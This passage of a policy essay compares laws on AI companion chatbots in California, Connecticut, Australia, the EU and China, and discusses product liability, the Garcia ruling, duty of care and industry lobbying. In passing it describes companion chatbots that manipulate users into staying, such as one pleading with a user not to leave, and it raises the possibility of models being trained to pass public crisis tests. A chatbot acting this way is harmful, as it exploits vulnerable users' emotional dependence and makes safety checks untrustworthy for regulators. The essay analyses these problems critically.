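SB 243 requires companies to tell adults that a chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Daniel chose Mara's face and voice from a menu, so he probably wouldn't be misled. He would still get New York's reminder every three hours, but trials of similar labels suggest that it would change little.

Protections for minors usually depend on whether the company knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages, although Georgia limits this duty according to the risk of sexual content.

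The focus on minors is political as well as developmental. A White House order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety, and JCOTS says several states concentrated on minors for that reason. As a result, the 68-year-old widow who fared worst in MIRROR-Eval would get fewer protections than a teenager.

### California's second law and Connecticut's test

SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, goes further than SB 243. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the new law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents. Companies that fail to act could be held liable.

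The most important part of SB 1119 for safety by design is the risk assessment. A June 2026 version required one from July 2027 "before making a new or substantially modified companion chatbot available", according to CalMatters' record of the bill. Under that wording, a company could leave an existing chatbot unassessed until its next major change. GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, a summary from September, describes the assessment as annual, which would close the gap. It also says that independent auditors must check compliance but that their reports will be confidential, so parents and researchers would know that an audit had taken place but not what it found.

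Connecticut's approach is stricter. From 2027, companies there may not offer minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. California lawmakers passed a similar test in 2025 in AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors if they were "foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm, as ArcaMax reported. Newsom did not sign the bill and approved SB 243 instead, according to CalMatters (2025).

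Connecticut's test may be almost impossible to pass if read literally. Any language model can produce a harmful reply to some sequence of messages, and no amount of testing can prove that it can't. Courts might read "capable" more narrowly. If they don't, the rule could work as a ban on AI companions for minors, and a company would gain nothing by making its product safer for them.

### Australia, the European Union and China

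Australia's code bases a company's duties on what its chatbot can produce. According to Fraser and colleagues, qualified staff must assess in writing the risk that the chatbot will generate restricted material, such as pornography or self-harm content. If the risk is high, the company must check users' ages. If it is medium, the company must either check ages or reduce the risk of harmful output. Penalties reach A$49.9 million.

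The code also applies to platforms where developers get their models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which must require customers to comply with Australian law. This could help regulators reach small developers they rarely notice, because even a one-person company has to get a model from somewhere. But the code has few rules about the relationship between user and companion, so it would do little about a companion that pleads with users to stay.

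The EU's main rule for companions is lighter. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, "unless this is obvious". A separate article bans manipulative techniques that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That ban might cover a companion that systematically isolates someone, but probably not one that keeps a user talking for an extra minute when they try to say goodbye.

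Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 came closer to staged regulation. They would require a security assessment when a company launches a human-like AI service, and another when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a human operator to take over when a user explicitly threatens suicide. The final rules may differ.

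The United States has no comparable federal law. In August 2026 JCOTS listed several proposals. One, the KIDS Act, had passed the House and would require crisis resources and break reminders for minors. Another, the SAFE BOTs Act, would prevent states from passing their own laws on the same matters.

### When a protocol exists only on paper

A company can satisfy a rule about protocols and still have a dangerous product. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an editorial in a medical journal (Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues, 2026), argues that laws such as SB 243 and New York's treat safety as a matter of disclosure and documents. Character.AI's first self-harm pop-up did not appear in most of a reporter's test conversations, yet a company with such a pop-up could plausibly say it maintained a protocol.

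The editorial cites a 2025 audit in which consumer chatbots responded to simulated teenagers in crisis. Fewer than half of the responses were clinically appropriate, and only 36% referred the user to a specific resource. Companion chatbots did worse than general assistants. The audit tested older models, but MIRROR-Eval still found a wide gap in referrals a year later.

Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues want independent testers to evaluate chatbots on standard crisis scenarios, with a failure threshold set in advance, public results and re-certification after major updates. They compare this to the repeated checks on medicines and medical devices. The comparison is imperfect because a drug stays the same between checks, while a company can change a chatbot overnight, which makes repeated testing both more necessary and more expensive.

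Companies could also train their models to pass public test scenarios. To make this harder, testers could keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly.

### Product liability and the Garcia ruling

Product liability can also push companies to act before launch, although the lawsuits come after someone has been hurt. In many American states, a plaintiff who claims a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The court weighs the alternative's added safety against its cost and its effect on the product's usefulness.

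Suppose Daniel's family sued over Mara's reply at 2 a.m. They might propose an alternative design that stops role-play and refers the user to a crisis line. General-purpose chatbots already make such referrals in most test conversations, which suggests the alternative is feasible. The company might answer that this design would constantly interrupt people writing sad stories. The family would also have to prove that the app's existing design contributed to Daniel's injury, which is often harder than showing that a better design existed.

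Under the federal rules of evidence, a family suing a company can't use a crisis pop-up that the company added later to prove that the earlier design was defective. The rule exists so that companies aren't afraid to fix their products. But if the company claims that a pop-up wasn't feasible, the family can use the later one to show that it was.

Courts first had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over Sewell Setzer III's death, the company argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

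The ruling is narrower than many accounts suggest, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Setzer's death. She also left open whether she might later treat a chatbot's output as speech, and other courts don't have to follow her. The case settled in January 2026, so no jury considered what a reasonable alternative design would have been. Florida law also lets a jury ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, so the outcome might not have depended on an alternative design.

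*The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill from the Consumer Federation of America, would treat chatbots as products under the law. It compares them to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails. The EU has already taken a similar step with its new product liability directive, which covers software and medically recognised psychological harm and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

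### A general duty or a list of rules

A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, whether or not a specific rule mentions it. Fraser and colleagues favour an open-ended duty because companies have power over people who rely on them emotionally. They would keep specific rules for known dangers, but following those rules wouldn't by itself prove that a company had met its duty. They warn that Britain set out to create a broad duty for online platforms and ended up with fairly specific rules, partly because companies wanted certainty.

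Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes a federal duty of care towards minors, with safety tests and public results. The advocacy group argues that such a law could probably have led OpenAI to catch the faults in ChatGPT for Teens before release. That is plausible, since outside testers found them within weeks of the launch. But it depends on who runs the tests, because OpenAI disputed the testers' findings and might have reached a different conclusion in its own assessment.

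The opposing view comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) recommends targeted safeguards and better parental controls, but opposes bans for minors, age checks for everyone and legal time limits. She argues that families differ and that vague definitions of harm lead to overly restrictive rules. She also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce requirements that differ from state to state.

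Her alternative to age checks is a "child flag" that parents can set once on a device. California has adopted something similar by requiring apps to request a user's age bracket from the operating system or app store. Either system protects privacy better than uploading identity documents to an app, but fails if a child uses a parent's device or the parent never sets an age.

ITIF also wants chatbots to deal with children's suicidal thoughts, so the two sides largely agree on crisis response, but they disagree about harms that lawmakers can't easily list. Campo knows what to build under a specific rule, while a general duty leaves him guessing what a court will consider reasonable. But a company can easily comply with a list of specific rules without making the relationship any healthier. A crisis protocol wouldn't stop Mara from saying she has one more thing to tell Daniel, and parental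 controls don't help a 23-year-old.

The best compromise is probably a short list of minimum safeguards for every company, plus a general duty for those large enough to study their products' effects. Small developers would know what to do before launch, and a company with millions of users couldn't use the lack of a specific rule as an excuse to ignore signs of dependence in its own data.

A duty also needs someone to enforce it. SB 243 lets people sue for at least $1,000 in damages, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Fraser and colleagues write that victims can sue under New York's law too, but Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues say the state's attorney general enforces it. Whether victims can sue matters because attorneys general often lack the staff to bring many cases.

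### Companies' part in writing the laws

In September 2026 NPR reported on companies drafting chatbot laws. Earlier that year, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but with changes that favoured companies. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excluded some products from Meta and Google. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue and narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a minor.

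Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The bills' similar wording suggests coordination, but Transformer didn't establish who wrote it. Some safety advocates saw the provisions on minors as a loophole. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also criticised these provisions, arguing that Hawaii's, for example, could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data on users' behaviour.

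The bills from Hawaii and Idaho later became law. Hawaii's is the only one of the twelve laws without exemptions for business chatbots or other narrow uses, so a company's support for a bill doesn't necessarily mean the final law will have many exemptions.

California provides clearer evidence of how lobbying can change a bill. Late amendments to SB 243 replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. JCOTS says industry representatives had asked for substantial changes. Common Sense Media and another child safety group withdrew their support, while the trade group TechNet still opposed the bill.

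Independent audits then returned in SB 1119. In April 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies called that bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless amended. OpenAI supported the law. It may have agreed with the law's aims, but it had also already built parental alerts and age prediction, and can afford auditors more easily than a startup can.

A rule that companies helped write can still be sound, because they know what their systems can do. Industry also drafted Australia's code, which Fraser and colleagues consider the most balanced of the approaches they compared. They disclose that one of them holds an honorary advisory role with eSafety, the Australian regulator. The important difference from the American bills is that the regulator had to approve Australia's code before it could take effect.
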